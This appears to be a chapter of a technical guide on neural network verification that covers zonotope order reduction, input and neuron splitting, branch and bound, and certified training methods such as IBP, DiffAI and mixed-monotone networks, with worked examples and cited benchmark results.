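Suppose an analysis boxes one generator g, and a neuron in the next layer has weights m₁, …, m_n. The generator contributes |m₁g₁ + … + m_ng_n| to the half-width of that neuron's range without boxing, and |m₁g₁| + … + |m_ng_n| with it. These are equal only if no two products mᵢgᵢ have opposite signs.

Boxing therefore doesn't loosen the next layer's bounds if the generator lies along an axis or the layer acts on each coordinate separately. Before a dense layer, it can loosen them a lot. If a neuron has 1,000 inputs and the products all have size 1 and random signs, their absolute values add up to 1,000, but the size of their sum is typically about 25. Boxing makes this generator's contribution about 40 times as large, although it changed no coordinate's range before the layer.

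With the standard zonotope transformer, the analysis loses the same amount of precision whether it boxes just before a ReLU or just after it, because the transformer scales each coordinate separately and boxing doesn't change the ranges that determine the slopes. Boxing afterwards is convenient because the new ReLU errors already lie along the axes, so the analysis can merge them with the box without further loss.

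### Choosing between boxing and absorption

RAZeR, the reduction method that Krsmanović and colleagues published in November 2026, uses this calculation to decide what to do with each surplus generator. Let M be the next linear map, B the matrix of kept generators that form a basis, and v = B⁻¹g the coefficients of g in that basis. The costs are

boxing: ‖|M||g|‖₁ − ‖Mg‖₁,

absorption: ‖|MB||v|‖₁ − ‖Mg‖₁.

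The last term is what g contributes to the ranges after the next step if the analysis leaves it alone. The first term is what it contributes after boxing or absorption, so each cost measures the added width one step later. The algorithm works as follows:

1. If the zonotope is within its limit of ρn generators, leave it unchanged.
2. Choose a basis B from the generators.
3. Compute both costs for every other generator, and absorb those for which absorption is cheaper.
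4. If too many generators remain, keep (ρ − 1)n of them and box the rest.

The kept generators of the zonotope in the earlier worked example are (3, 1) and (1, 2). Suppose the next layer computes x − y and x + y. The table shows how much each surplus generator adds to the sum of the two half-widths.

| Surplus generator | Left alone | Boxed | Absorbed | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, −0.3) | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.68 | Boxing |
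| (0.2, 0.4) | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 | Absorption |
| (−0.1, 0.2) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.04 | Boxing |
| (0.3, 0.1) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Absorption |

RAZeR absorbs the second and fourth generators, which are parallel to ones it keeps. If the limit is four generators, it can stop there without boxing. The maxima after the next layer are 4.5 for x − y and 8.3 for x + y, the same as without reduction. Boxing all four surplus generators also leaves four generators, but raises the maxima to 5.1 and 9.1.

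Krsmanović and colleagues tested the method on eleven nonlinear dynamical systems, each with limits of 3, 5, 10 and 20 generators per dimension. In each of these 44 runs, the computed set could grow until the analysis broke down.

| Method | Runs completed out of 44 |
|---|---|
| RAZeR | 44 |
| Boxing (Girard) | 43 |
| Boxing the shortest generators (Combastel) | 39 |
| Boxing along principal directions | 18 |
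| Absorption (Scott) | 9 |

RAZeR matched or beat the best of the four other methods in 82% of cases, even though a user would not know in advance which of them was best. It took about 10% more time on average. In the LORE scenario with three generators per dimension, RAZeR's final half-width was 0.268, compared with 0.326 for the best of the others.

The method did clearly worse in two scenarios, JET and ROBE. With a limit of three generators per dimension, it gave 0.159 on JET, where absorption alone gave 0.028, and 0.0188 on ROBE, where Combastel's boxing gave 0.0025. The gap narrowed as the limit rose, and at 20 generators per dimension it had nearly disappeared on ROBE. Krsmanović and colleagues attribute these failures to inaccurate predictions of the next map, because a nonlinear system has to be linearised again at every step. The results of a second version, which ignores the next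 map, support this explanation. This version absorbs a generator if the immediate enlargement is below a fixed fraction of the generator's size. With a fraction of 0.1, it gave 0.043 on JET and 0.0012 on ROBE.

In a neural network, the next map is already known. If the verifier reduces the zonotope after a ReLU, M is the weight matrix of the next affine layer. Before the output, M can contain the requirement's comparisons, such as the winning class's score minus each of the others, so that boxing adds less width in those directions. However, the time needed to invert the basis grows with the cube of the layer's width, which is a problem for layers with thousands of neurons. RAZeR also accounts for only the next map, so it can cause a loss of precision that a later layer magnifies. Krsmanović and colleagues name neural network verification as a suitable use, but their experiments cover only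 dynamical systems.

### Planning several reductions ahead

An analysis can also try out sequences of reductions before choosing one. *Predictive Zonotope Reduction* (Krsmanović, Kohn and colleagues, 2026) does this for a monitor that checks whether a simulated robot arm enters a forbidden region. Every sensor reading has a bounded error, so the zonotope of possible states gains generators as readings arrive. Whenever the number of generators exceeds a limit, a controller simulates the next few steps with different sequences drawn from four reduction operators. It compares each result with a simulation without reduction, applies the first operator of the best sequence and then plans again. All four operators are sound, so the monitor cannot miss a violation that the unreduced set would reveal, but it can raise false alarms.

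| Choice of operator | False alarms |
|---|---|
| Always boxing along principal directions | 62.11% |
| Always absorption | 39.70% |
| Always boxing (Girard) | 32.60% |
| Always boxing the shortest generators | 29.68% |
| Best operator for the current step | 1.96% |
| Five steps ahead, with predicted readings | 1.78% |
| Five steps ahead, with the actual future readings | 1.76% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from switching between operators, and planning ahead added little. The controllers chose absorption about 85% of the time, although it performed badly when used alone. Repeated absorption can leave a nearly parallel basis, and the researchers suspect that an occasional boxing step restores a good one. The later RAZeR study supports this, because the accumulated cost of absorption rose until the controller switched to boxing and then fell.

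In that study, RAZeR was on average five times faster than a controller that considers only the current step and 100 times faster than one that plans five steps ahead. It was also at least as tight in many scenarios. A direct cost formula therefore seems a better choice than simulation for most uses.

### What more generators buy

Allowing more generators is the simplest way to lose less precision, but it helps only if order reduction causes the loss. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026) tested this in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification without Set Propagation*, using eight-layer networks that predict the next state of either two connected water tanks or a pendulum. The analysis feeds each output zonotope back into the network as the next input, and encloses the surplus generators in a box once per time step.

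With 20 generators per dimension, the enclosure for the tanks exploded, and its median size passed one million after eleven time steps, although the sampled states converged. The researchers then repeated the analysis on both systems with 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 generators per dimension. Going from 20 to 200 made the enclosure about ten times smaller after 20 time steps, with little change between 100 and 200. But the explosion did not start any later, since the median time step at which the enclosure first became more than 100 times as large as the sampled set was the same for every limit.

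A tenfold improvement helps little when a set is millions of times too large. The reductions did not determine when the explosion began, so its main cause was probably the error from enclosing the activation functions in all eight layers, which passes through the network again at every time step. Depth also mattered. With the three-layer networks for the tanks, the enclosures were 1.3 times as large as the sampled set at first and 4.3 times as large after 33 time steps.

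More generators helped much more in the recurrent networks that Xie and Alanwar studied. They changed one token at different distances from the end of the text and measured how large a change the analysis could certify. Boxes certified nothing 128 or more tokens from the end. For most documents, a zonotope with 2,048 generators could still certify changes 128 tokens from the end in GRU networks, and 512 tokens from the end in LSTM networks, that were at least a tenth as large as those it certified for the last token. This distance grew with the number of generators, although they tested only one set of trained networks on about 50 documents.

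A user can run the analysis twice, once with the usual limit on generators and once with a much higher one. If the output bound hardly changes, allowing more generators will not make the proof succeed.

### Telling a loose set from a real violation

When a proof fails, the quickest check is to look for a real counterexample. Standard attacks follow the network's gradient towards a wrong answer. Koller and colleagues instead find the point of the output zonotope that is furthest into the unsafe region, read off the multipliers of the input generators at that point, and run the network on the input these multipliers describe. This takes little extra time, but it works only if the reductions have left the input's multipliers intact. On a benchmark of sentence classifiers, the method found counterexamples for 647 problems within 50 rounds, compared with 257 for a simple gradient attack.

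A failed search is inconclusive, so the next check is to repeat the analysis without relaxation on a case small enough to allow it, such as one with a smaller ε or a shorter line segment. If the proof succeeds without relaxation and fails with it, relaxation caused the failure. If both analyses fail, the cause may be the enclosures of the activation functions or a real violation, and relaxing less will probably not help.

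To find where precision is lost, the user can run the network on a few thousand sampled inputs and compare each neuron's computed range with its observed range. A layer where the ratio of computed to observed range jumps is a good place to start looking. The samples may miss extreme values, so the ratio can overstate the looseness. Fingerhut and colleagues measured this ratio at the output of networks trained on a function of one variable. With zonotopes, it rose from 1.08 for two layers to 1.14 for four and 1.38 for eight. This suggests that the looseness builds up across all the layers rather than coming from a single enlargement.

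A verifier that has replaced the network with a smaller one can check its counterexamples by running them on the original network. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the original network computes 34x and the smaller one 70x, for x between 20 and 21, and the output must not exceed 800. At x = 20 the smaller network outputs 1,400 but the original outputs 680, so the counterexample is spurious, meaning it exists only in the approximation.

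After a failed proof, an analysis usually undoes some of the merging and tries again. Here that restores the original network, so the whole process takes longer than verifying the original directly. Cohen and colleagues instead change the requirement. On this range the smaller network's output exceeds the original's by at least 1,400 − 714 = 686, so proving that the smaller network's output stays below 800 + 686 = 1,486 is enough. The proof succeeds because that output is at most 1,470. In this tiny case, 714 is the original network's maximum, which would already have settled the question. The method can save time only where a bound on the difference is easier to obtain than a direct proof.

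### Relaxing less, or later

If the proof fails because of relaxation, the analysis can keep more generators, box fewer segments or carry back-substitution through more layers. It can also enlarge later, because an early enlargement widens the inputs of all later ReLUs. This can make stable neurons unstable, and each newly unstable neuron adds its own error. An enlargement just before the output does not have this effect.

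It is often sensible to start with a coarse analysis and refine it only when it fails. Bassan and colleagues do this with reduced networks, which they enlarge step by step until the result is good enough. For zonotopes, the time for an affine layer is proportional to the number of generators, so if the analysis doubles its limit on generators after each failure, all the attempts together take less than about twice as long as the last one. The user does not have to guess the right limit in advance, and easy proofs stay fast.

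### Splitting the input region

Splitting the input region into parts reduces every source of loss, because each part gives the neurons narrower ranges. The property holds for the whole region if the verifier proves it for every part. If the proof fails on some parts, the verifier splits only those again.

Take the earlier network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), with x between 0 and 2. The true maximum of y is 1, but box analysis gives 2. On the part from 0 to 1, the second term is zero and box analysis gives the correct maximum. On a part from a to a + w with a at least 1, it gives

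(a + w) − (a − 1) = 1 + w.

Two parts of width 0.5 are therefore enough to prove y ≤ 1.5 between 1 and 2. Proving y ≤ 1.01 takes 100 parts, because splitting shrinks the loss without removing its cause.

Halving every coordinate once gives 32 parts for five inputs and about 10²³⁶ for the 784 pixels of a small image, so verifiers split one coordinate at a time. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes two common rules for choosing the coordinate. The simpler one splits the widest coordinate, ignoring how much the output depends on it. The other estimates how much each split would improve the bound, using coefficients that the verifier has already computed. If two inputs have widths 2 and 1 and coefficients 0.1 and 3, they contribute 0.2 and 3 to the width of the output bound. The simpler rule splits the first input, while the other splits the second, which accounts for nearly all of the width.

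### Splitting on a neuron's sign

A verifier can instead split an unstable ReLU into two cases, according to whether its input is negative or positive. The ReLU is affine in each case, so enclosing it loses no precision. In the example, splitting on the sign of x − 1 gives y = x for x up to 1 and y = 1 after that. A domain that tracks how values depend on x, such as zonotopes, then finds the exact maximum with two cases, whereas boxes needed about a hundred parts to come within 0.01 of it.

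Repeating this is called branch and bound. The verifier computes a bound for each case, drops the cases it can prove and splits the others. Once the sign of every unstable neuron is fixed, the network is affine on the inputs in that case, so the verifier can decide it exactly. Branch and bound can therefore make a verifier complete for ReLU networks, apart from rounding, but k unstable neurons can lead to 2^k cases. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* explains that verifiers tighten the bounds after every split to slow this growth.

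The order of the splits greatly affects the running time, because a poor choice near the start duplicates work in every later case. One common rule, BaBSR, scores each neuron by a quick estimate of the improvement from splitting it. Another, FSB, uses these scores to shortlist splits, then tries each one and computes the actual bounds. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, simulate two splits in a row, but only near the start of the search because this is slow.

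One of their scoring rules gives a split the score ab/(a + b + 1), where a and b are the numbers of further neurons whose signs it fixes in each of the two cases. Fixing five in each case scores about 2.3, while fixing nine in one and one in the other scores 0.8, because the case with only one fixed would remain almost as hard as before. Tests with the verifiers Marabou and α,β-CROWN showed consistent speedups and up to 57% more solved problems.

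Simulating splits also yields facts that hold without any split. Suppose the lower bound on a neuron's input is −1, but simulating a split on another neuron raises it to 0.1 in one case and 0.3 in the other. The input is then at least 0.1 either way, so the neuron is stable and needs no split of its own. Davis and colleagues use this in Marabou but not in α,β-CROWN, where, as in DeepPoly, tighter bounds at one layer can lead to looser ones later.

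For properties that compare two runs of a network, *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) splits on the sign of the difference between a neuron's values in the two runs. The method splits only after a test shows that the counterexample is spurious.

### Refining only where the proof fails

Often an analysis can already rule out a violation for most of the input region. Koller and colleagues use the links between input and output to discard this part. In their example, the input multipliers β₁ and β₂ range over [−1, 1], the first output is

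y₁ = 1 + β₁/2 − β₂/2,

and outputs with y₁ ≥ 3/2 are unsafe. An unsafe output therefore requires β₁ − β₂ ≥ 1. This condition leaves a triangle with an eighth of the area of the original square. The analysis can start again from the triangle, with narrower ranges and smaller errors, and may be able to shrink it further.

Shrinking the set is sound here, though it usually isn't, because the discarded inputs have already been proved safe. The new output element no longer contains every output of the original region, but it still contains every unsafe one. If the element contains no unsafe outputs, the region therefore produces none.

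Koller and colleagues added this step to a branch-and-bound verifier and compared the versions with and without it on two benchmarks. The averages cover only the problems that both versions solved.

| | Collision avoidance, without | Collision avoidance, with | Sentence classifiers, without | Sentence classifiers, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of subproblems | 1,611 | 652 | 4,402 | 1,529 |
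| Longest time for a problem | 32.5 s | 15.1 s | 19.9 s | 12.4 s |
| Longest time for a round | 0.119 s | 0.303 s | 0.054 s | 0.089 s |
| Problems solved | 99.5% | 99.5% | 80.8% | 89.2% |

Each round took longer, but the verifier needed far fewer rounds. It solved more problems only on the sentence classifiers, because it could already solve nearly all the collision-avoidance problems.

The same verifier chooses the next split by calculating how strongly each input or neuron affects the size of the output zonotope. A network's ordinary gradient shows how its output changes near one input, but not where the enclosure is loose. A neuron can strongly affect the output yet cause no loss of precision, for example because it is stable.

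### From symptom to remedy

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| An attack finds an input with an unacceptable output | A real violation | Confirm it by running the network, then change the network or the requirement |
| The analysis runs out of memory before the output | Too many generators or segments | Relax more, first where the next layer mixes coordinates least |
| On a small case, the proof succeeds only without relaxation | Relaxation that is too coarse | Raise the limit, enlarge later, or choose reductions by the next layer's weights |
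| A much higher generator limit hardly changes the bound | Enclosures of the activation functions | Optimise the slopes or split unstable neurons |
| Computed ranges grow by a steady factor while sampled ranges do not | The wrapping effect | Box less often, or use a shape that the layer preserves |
| Absorption suddenly makes generators very long | A nearly parallel basis | Box the surplus once, then return to absorption |
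| The network has few inputs, with wide ranges | An input region that is too large | Split the inputs that contribute most to the output bound |
| The network has many inputs but few unstable neurons | Loss at those neurons | Split on their signs, with lookahead for the first splits |
| Only a small part of the region could be unsafe | Effort spent on inputs already proved safe | Discard the safe part and repeat the analysis |
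| Attacks find nothing and splitting runs out of time | Undecided | Report "unknown", or prove the property for a smaller ε |

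## Can a network be trained so that enlargement costs little?

A network can learn weights for which even a coarse analysis gives tight bounds, if the training loss depends on those bounds. Researchers call this certified training. It usually makes the network less accurate on unaltered inputs.

Certified training can make a network much easier to verify. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) first trained a CIFAR-10 network against attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 2/255. It classified 88.67% of the images correctly and withstood a strong set of attacks on 72.41%, but a verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds. They then used certified training on a second network with the same architecture. Its accuracy was only 79.21%, but the verifier certified 65.08%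 of the images.

### Computing the loss on the abstract output

Training lowers a loss by following its gradient. For an image of class y and output scores z, the usual loss is

log(1 + Σ exp(zᵢ − z_y)), summed over the other classes i.

Certified training passes the whole permitted region through the analysis and computes the same loss from the worst scores the bounds allow, which are the lower bound for class y and the upper bounds for all other classes. *PaRoT* (Ayers, Eiras and colleagues, 2020) describes this step geometrically. Its program draws a box around the output element, picks the corner furthest from the correct answer, and adds the loss at that corner to the ordinary loss.

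The abstract element contains every true output, so the loss at its worst corner is an upper bound on the loss for any permitted input. Training against attacks instead uses a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because an attack may miss the worst input.

With boxes, the method is called interval bound propagation (IBP). The program can differentiate the half-widths |W|r after an affine layer and the interval endpoints after a ReLU, so the gradient shows how each weight affects the bounds.

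For example, let x lie between −1 and 1, and let two hidden neurons both compute ReLU(x). The output is

z = a·ReLU(x) + b·ReLU(x).

The weights (2, −1) and (1/2, 1/2) both give z = ReLU(x). Suppose there are two classes and the correct class's score exceeds the other's by z + 1/2.

| Weights a, b | True range of z | Box range of z | Ordinary loss at x = 0 | Loss from the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
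| 2, −1 | [0, 1] | [−1, 2] | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| 1/2, 1/2 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Unlike ordinary training, the box loss can distinguish the two networks, because box analysis treats the hidden values as independent and allows the first to be 0 while the second is 1. For negative b, the lower bound on the lead is b + 1/2, so the loss falls as b rises. With a learning rate of 1, a single step moves b from −1 to about −0.38. Lowering a by the same amount would leave the network's function unchanged.

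Certified training discourages weights whose effects cancel. Many useful functions rely on such cancellation, which is probably one reason this training lowers ordinary accuracy.

Training on the full region from the start tends to fail because the bounds of an untrained network are very wide. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe the usual remedy, in which training begins with the ordinary loss, then raises ε gradually from 0 and can shift weight from the ordinary loss to the abstract one. They found this shift in weight important for getting the best results from IBP, although work before theirs had dropped it as unnecessary.

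### Where DiffAI placed its abstract layers

A designer can also adapt the analysis to the network. Mirman and colleagues do this with correlation and decorrelation layers, which they call abstract layers because they affect only the analysis, not the network's ordinary output. Their training system, DiffAI, includes these layers during training, so the weights adapt to them.

In every network, one such layer turned the whole box term into shared errors just before the last affine layer, so the affine layer added no looseness. For ResNet-Tiny, a 12-layer residual network with 312,000 neurons, Mirman and colleagues compared two arrangements of further layers. In the table, "add" means turning the given number of box terms into shared errors, and "keep" means boxing all but the given number of shared errors.

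| Position | FewCombo | ManyFixed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first layer | Add 32 | Add 32 |
| After the first layer | Keep 8 | Add 16, keep 16 |
| After the first residual block | Keep 4 | Add 8, keep 8 |
| After the second block | Keep none | Add 8, keep 8 |
| After the third block | – | Add 4, keep 4 |
| After the fourth block | – | Keep none |
| Before the fully connected layers | Add 10 | – |

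They trained on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255.

| Arrangement | Seconds per pass through the data | Correct | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further layers | 130 | 29.4% | 17.7% |
| FewCombo | 220 | 29.0% | 19.6% |
| ManyFixed | 345 | 28.9% | 19.2% |

The extra layers raised the verified share by up to two percentage points, but ManyFixed, which has more of them, took longer and did not improve the share more. Mirman and colleagues suspect that the choice of which shared errors to keep is worse when new ones are added immediately before it.

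The benefit did not carry over reliably to deeper networks. On the 18-layer SkipNet-18, abstract layers raised accuracy from 28.5% to 29.5% but lowered the verified share from 20.5% to 18.5%. Changing the training region mattered more there. Training on one box around the whole region left accuracy at 10.2%, about the same as random guessing among ten classes. Training succeeded when the program used smaller boxes around random points in the region and let them grow.

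The best ResNet-34 reached 35.1% accuracy with 19.5% verified, and the 99-layer DenseNet-100 reached 36.4% with 21.9% verified. Neither used further abstract layers. Both were far larger than earlier provably trained networks, but seven-layer networks now have much higher certified accuracy at the same ε.

### Looser domains often train better networks

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* that tighter bounds usually do not give a better training signal. They trained the same networks with each of five kinds of analysis and certified each network with the analysis used to train it. They measured the tightness of each analysis on one normally trained MNIST network, as the area under the curve of certified share against ε, so a higher score means a tighter analysis.

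| Analysis used in training | Tightness score | Certified, MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Certified, CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes (IBP) | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| Hybrid zonotopes | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| Boxes, with CROWN for the output | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| Zonotopes | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | Out of memory |

Plain boxes came first in five of the six combinations of dataset and network. The exception was a small dense network on Fashion MNIST, where boxes with CROWN for the output certified 41.1% and plain boxes certified 40.4%.

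A theorem in the same paper makes this result even more surprising. If one analysis is at least as tight as another on every network, its best certified share over all possible weights is at least as high, because with any given weights it certifies everything the looser analysis does. The version of hybrid zonotopes in the experiment is provably tighter than boxes. It would therefore certify at least 86.8% with the weights from box training, but training with hybrid zonotopes reached only 83.7%, so gradient descent missed better weights. The theorem concerns only the best possible weights, so it does not predict the result of training.

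### Jumps and curves in the loss

Jovanović and colleagues propose two explanations. The first is discontinuity, where a tiny change in a weight makes the bound jump. For example, a network with input x between −1 and 1 and a learned weight w might output ReLU(x + w) + 1. Its true minimum is 1 for every w between −1 and 1. When w is at most 0, CROWN bounds the ReLU below by 0, which gives the correct bound of 1. When w is slightly above 0, CROWN uses the line x + w instead, and the bound drops to w, almost 0. The gradient just before the switch is zero, so it does not reflect the drop.

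The bounds from hybrid zonotopes jump at a different place, where a ReLU becomes stable and the analysis switches from a box bound to an exact relation. The bounds from boxes and ordinary zonotopes change continuously with the weights.

The second explanation is sensitivity, which measures how complicated the bound becomes as the first layer's weights change. With boxes, the bound is a piecewise linear function of the size of the change. Zonotopes and CROWN use the slope u/(u − l), where u and l both depend on the weights, and later layers multiply and add such ratios. For three affine layers with two ReLU layers between them and 100 neurons in each, the bound can be a ratio of polynomials of degree up to 60,000. Such functions can have many local optima in which gradient descent gets stuck.

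The most direct evidence concerns jumps in the training loss. Jovanović and colleagues loosened box training by widening every interval by ω at both ends before each ReLU. In other versions, the extra width varied between 0 and ω and jumped as the bounds changed. These versions are always tighter than the first, but their loss is discontinuous. The table gives average certified shares on MNIST over four runs.

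| Largest extra width ω | Constant width, no jumps | Few jumps | A thousand times as many jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 81.8% | 57.0% |
| 2 | 73.4% | 78.3% | 11.3% |

The tighter version trained better with few jumps but much worse with very many, and at ω = 2 the result was about what a network gets by answering "1" to every image.

The case for sensitivity is more indirect because the calculated degrees are only upper limits. The two properties also do not fully predict the ranking. Boxes with CROWN for the output have both disadvantages, but they beat zonotopes, which have only one, in all six combinations. Jovanović and colleagues tried to repair the tighter analyses, for example by keeping the lower line in CROWN fixed, but each repair tended to worsen another property, and none of the modified analyses beat boxes.

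### When tighter bounds help

The result depends partly on ε and on how carefully researchers tune the training. Kaulen and colleagues automatically searched the training settings of several methods, running 300 trials per method on each problem. One of these methods, CROWN-IBP, can mix the loss from boxes with the loss from tighter CROWN bounds at the output. The table gives the settings they chose for comparison with earlier work on CIFAR-10.

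| Method | Correct, ε = 2/255 | Certified, ε = 2/255 | Correct, ε = 8/255 | Certified, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.18% | 55.99% | 50.98% | 35.35% |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33% | 60.94% | 52.47% | 34.41% |

For the smaller ε, the tighter bounds improved both figures. The search also favoured keeping a large share of the CROWN loss until the end of training. For the larger ε, the best certified results required reducing that share almost to zero.

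Most of the strongest current methods combine box bounds with attacks. SABR uses an attack to find a likely worst input, then propagates a small box around it. MTL-IBP calculates the box loss on the full region and mixes it with the loss at an input found by an attack. Neither method's loss is a valid bound on the worst-case loss, but this is harmless because a sound verifier checks the finished network separately.

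AD-CERT, a method by Melis and colleagues, keeps the box loss but replaces the attack loss with one that trains the network to match a teacher network already trained against attacks. The network learns to give the same class probabilities on an attacked image as the teacher gives on the original. When the researchers reduced the weight of the box loss on Tiny ImageNet, ordinary accuracy rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but then fell sharply.

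The next table lists the best certified results from the two 2026 studies.

| Dataset and ε | Method | Correct | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP, retuned | 98.52% | 94.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, ReLU networks | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, any architecture | SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP, retuned | 39.75% | 30.67% |

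SortNet's architecture ensures that its outputs never change by more than its inputs do, and it does not use ReLUs. Among ReLU networks at ε = 8/255, the newest method is half a percentage point ahead of well-tuned IBP, and Kaulen and colleagues treat differences of up to half a point as possibly due to chance. They conclude that progress at this ε has stalled.

The figures are also somewhat too high because researchers in this field commonly choose their settings using the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues used separate images to choose them, every method did worse on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

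Training can also avoid enlargement entirely. In *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis*, Chung and Kousik (2025) use the hybrid zonotope from control theory, whose binary variables represent every ReLU exactly. Their loss depends on how far the input set would have to shrink for its outputs to avoid an unsafe region. They demonstrated the method on networks with up to 240 neurons, whereas the networks in DiffAI had hundreds of thousands.

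### Exact analysis with one input

Even perfect training could not remove every loss of precision, because some functions have no ReLU network that a given analysis can bound exactly. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2024) study which functions have such a network. They consider continuous functions made of finitely many linear pieces, and require the analysis to return the true output range for every input box. Their results for functions of one variable are as follows.

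| Analysis | Functions that never decrease, or never increase | Convex functions | All piecewise linear functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | Yes | Not all | No |
| DeepPoly with a fixed lower slope of 0 or 1 | Yes | Yes | Open |
| Triangles | Yes | Yes | Open |
| All neurons of a layer enclosed jointly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

**Boxes.** For every monotone function (one that never decreases or never increases), some ReLU network computes it and box analysis is exact on that network. Other networks for the same function can still be loose. For example, the earlier network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) gave [−1, 2] for x between 0 and 2, although the true range is [0, 1]. The network

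1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x))

computes the same function. Here the inner ReLU lies in [0, 2], the outer one in [0, 1] and the output in [0, 1], which is exact. The proof builds every monotone function from steps like this one. It does not imply that training will find such a network.

No ReLU network that computes |x| has an exact box analysis on every interval. The analysis may still give exact bounds on some intervals, or bounds that are close enough for a proof.

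DeepPoly and the triangle relaxation can both bound |x| exactly when it is written as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For x between −1 and 1, the two upper lines add up to (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1, which is the true maximum, and both lower bounds are 0. The theorem extends this to every convex function, but again only for suitably chosen networks.

Triangle analysis is exact for many more such networks. One can write a convex function as a linear term plus one ReLU for each bend, with each ReLU opening to the left or right, and triangle analysis is exact for every choice of directions. For a function with ten bends and a flat section, that gives 1,024 networks, while DeepPoly with slope 0 is exact for only one of them. Baader and colleagues suggest that training with tighter analyses could therefore produce better networks if someone solved the optimisation problems, but the count alone does not establish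 this.

A network with one hidden layer can represent any piecewise linear function of one variable in a way that makes a joint enclosure of all its neurons exact. This theorem does not cover the enclosures that practical verifiers use, which join only a few neurons at a time and take less computation.

### Exact analysis with several inputs

With two inputs, triangle analysis already fails for the larger of two numbers, max(x, y). The simplest network for it computes y + ReLU(x − y). If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, the triangle's upper line gives

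y + (x − y + 1)/2 = (x + y + 1)/2.

At x = y = 1 this is 3/2, but the true maximum is 1.

Baader and colleagues prove that no other finite ReLU network avoids the problem. For any network that computes max(x, y), there is a small region around a point with x = y in which every ReLU either is stable or switches exactly where x = y. In that region, triangle analysis of the network is no tighter than triangle analysis of a network with a single ReLU applied to x − y, which is loose. Boxes and DeepPoly are no tighter than triangles, so they fail too.

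The theorem rules out bounds that are exact on all input boxes, but they can be exact on some. If x is always larger than y on a box, the ReLU is stable and the bound is exact. On other boxes, a verifier can split on the sign of x − y and solve each case exactly. The theorem does not cover joint enclosures of several neurons with more than one input.

It also does not rule out very good approximations. Baader and colleagues summarise an earlier theorem that, for any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any permitted error, some ReLU network approximates the function so well that its box bounds are within that error on every input box. But the construction requires wider networks as the permitted error shrinks, and the theorem does not provide a way to train one.

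### Networks built for two forward passes

The function max(x, y) never decreases when x or y increases, so its exact range over a box is easy to find by evaluating it at two opposite corners. In October 2026, Fingerhut and colleagues presented mixed-monotone networks, which use this shortcut. The network is a difference of two parts,

Φ(x) = P(x) − N(x).

Neither part can decrease when an input increases, because its weights are non-negative and its activation functions never decrease. For inputs between the corners a and b, the output therefore lies between

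P(a) − N(b) and P(b) − N(a).

Evaluating both parts at both corners takes about as long as two ordinary runs of the network. Box analysis of the same network gives the same bounds.

How tight they are depends on how the network divides its function between the two parts. Let f(x) = 1 − |x − 1| for x between 0 and 2, so f rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0.

| P(x) | N(x) | Enclosure |
|---|---|---|
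| x | 2 max(x − 1, 0) | [−2, 2] |
| min(x, 1) | max(x − 1, 0) | [−1, 1] |

Fingerhut and colleagues prove that for a function with one input and one output, the enclosure's width cannot be less than the function's total rise and fall, which is 2 here. The second division is therefore the best possible, but its enclosure is still twice as wide as the true range. With several inputs, the lower limit is the largest total rise and fall along any path on which no input decreases.

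The training loss is the prediction error plus β times the enclosure's width. On a test function of one variable, β = 0 gave enclosures 1.82 times as wide as the range found by sampling. With β = 0.05, this ratio fell to 1.004 without reducing accuracy. With β = 1, the predictions became noticeably worse.

Fingerhut and colleagues also compared the bounds with those of other methods on networks for this test function. The widths are again relative to the sampled range.

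| Method | Width, four layers | Width, eight layers | Milliseconds, eight layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two corners | 1.17 | 1.05 | 0.21 |
| IBP | 1.17 | 1.05 | 2.35 |
| CROWN | 1.13 | 1.26 | 53.8 |
| α-CROWN | 1.002 | 1.002 | 4,330 |

On the eight-layer networks, the two-corner method was tighter than CROWN and 256 times as fast. α-CROWN was tighter still but took about 20,000 times as long. The two-corner method works less well on shallow networks. In a separate comparison on two-layer networks, its enclosures were 5.9 times as wide as the sampled range, compared with 1.08 times for zonotopes on ordinary networks.

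The restriction on weights also reduces accuracy. Fingerhut and colleagues measure this by R², the share of the variation in the data that the network explains, and report differences of at most 0.011 from ordinary networks. In the worst case, R² fell from 0.9998 to 0.9895, so the unexplained share was about fifty times as large. Their experiments cover only predicting numerical values, so it is not yet known whether the design can match certified training on image classification.
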